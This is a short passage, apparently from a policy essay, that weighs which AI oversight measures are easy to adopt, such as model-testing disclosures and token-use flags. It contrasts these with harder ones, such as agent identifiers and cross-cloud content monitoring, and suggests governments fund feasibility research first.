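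That argument is strongest for measures that extend work companies already do. A developer that already tests its new models could include older ones in a regular disclosure, and a provider that already counts tokens could flag use beyond its test budget. The argument is weaker for universal agent identifiers or content monitoring across cloud companies, which would need new technical standards and privacy law before anyone knew whether they worked. Goemans and colleagues call for research into whether these mechanisms are feasible. A government could fund that research now without requiring anyone to adopt the mechanisms.
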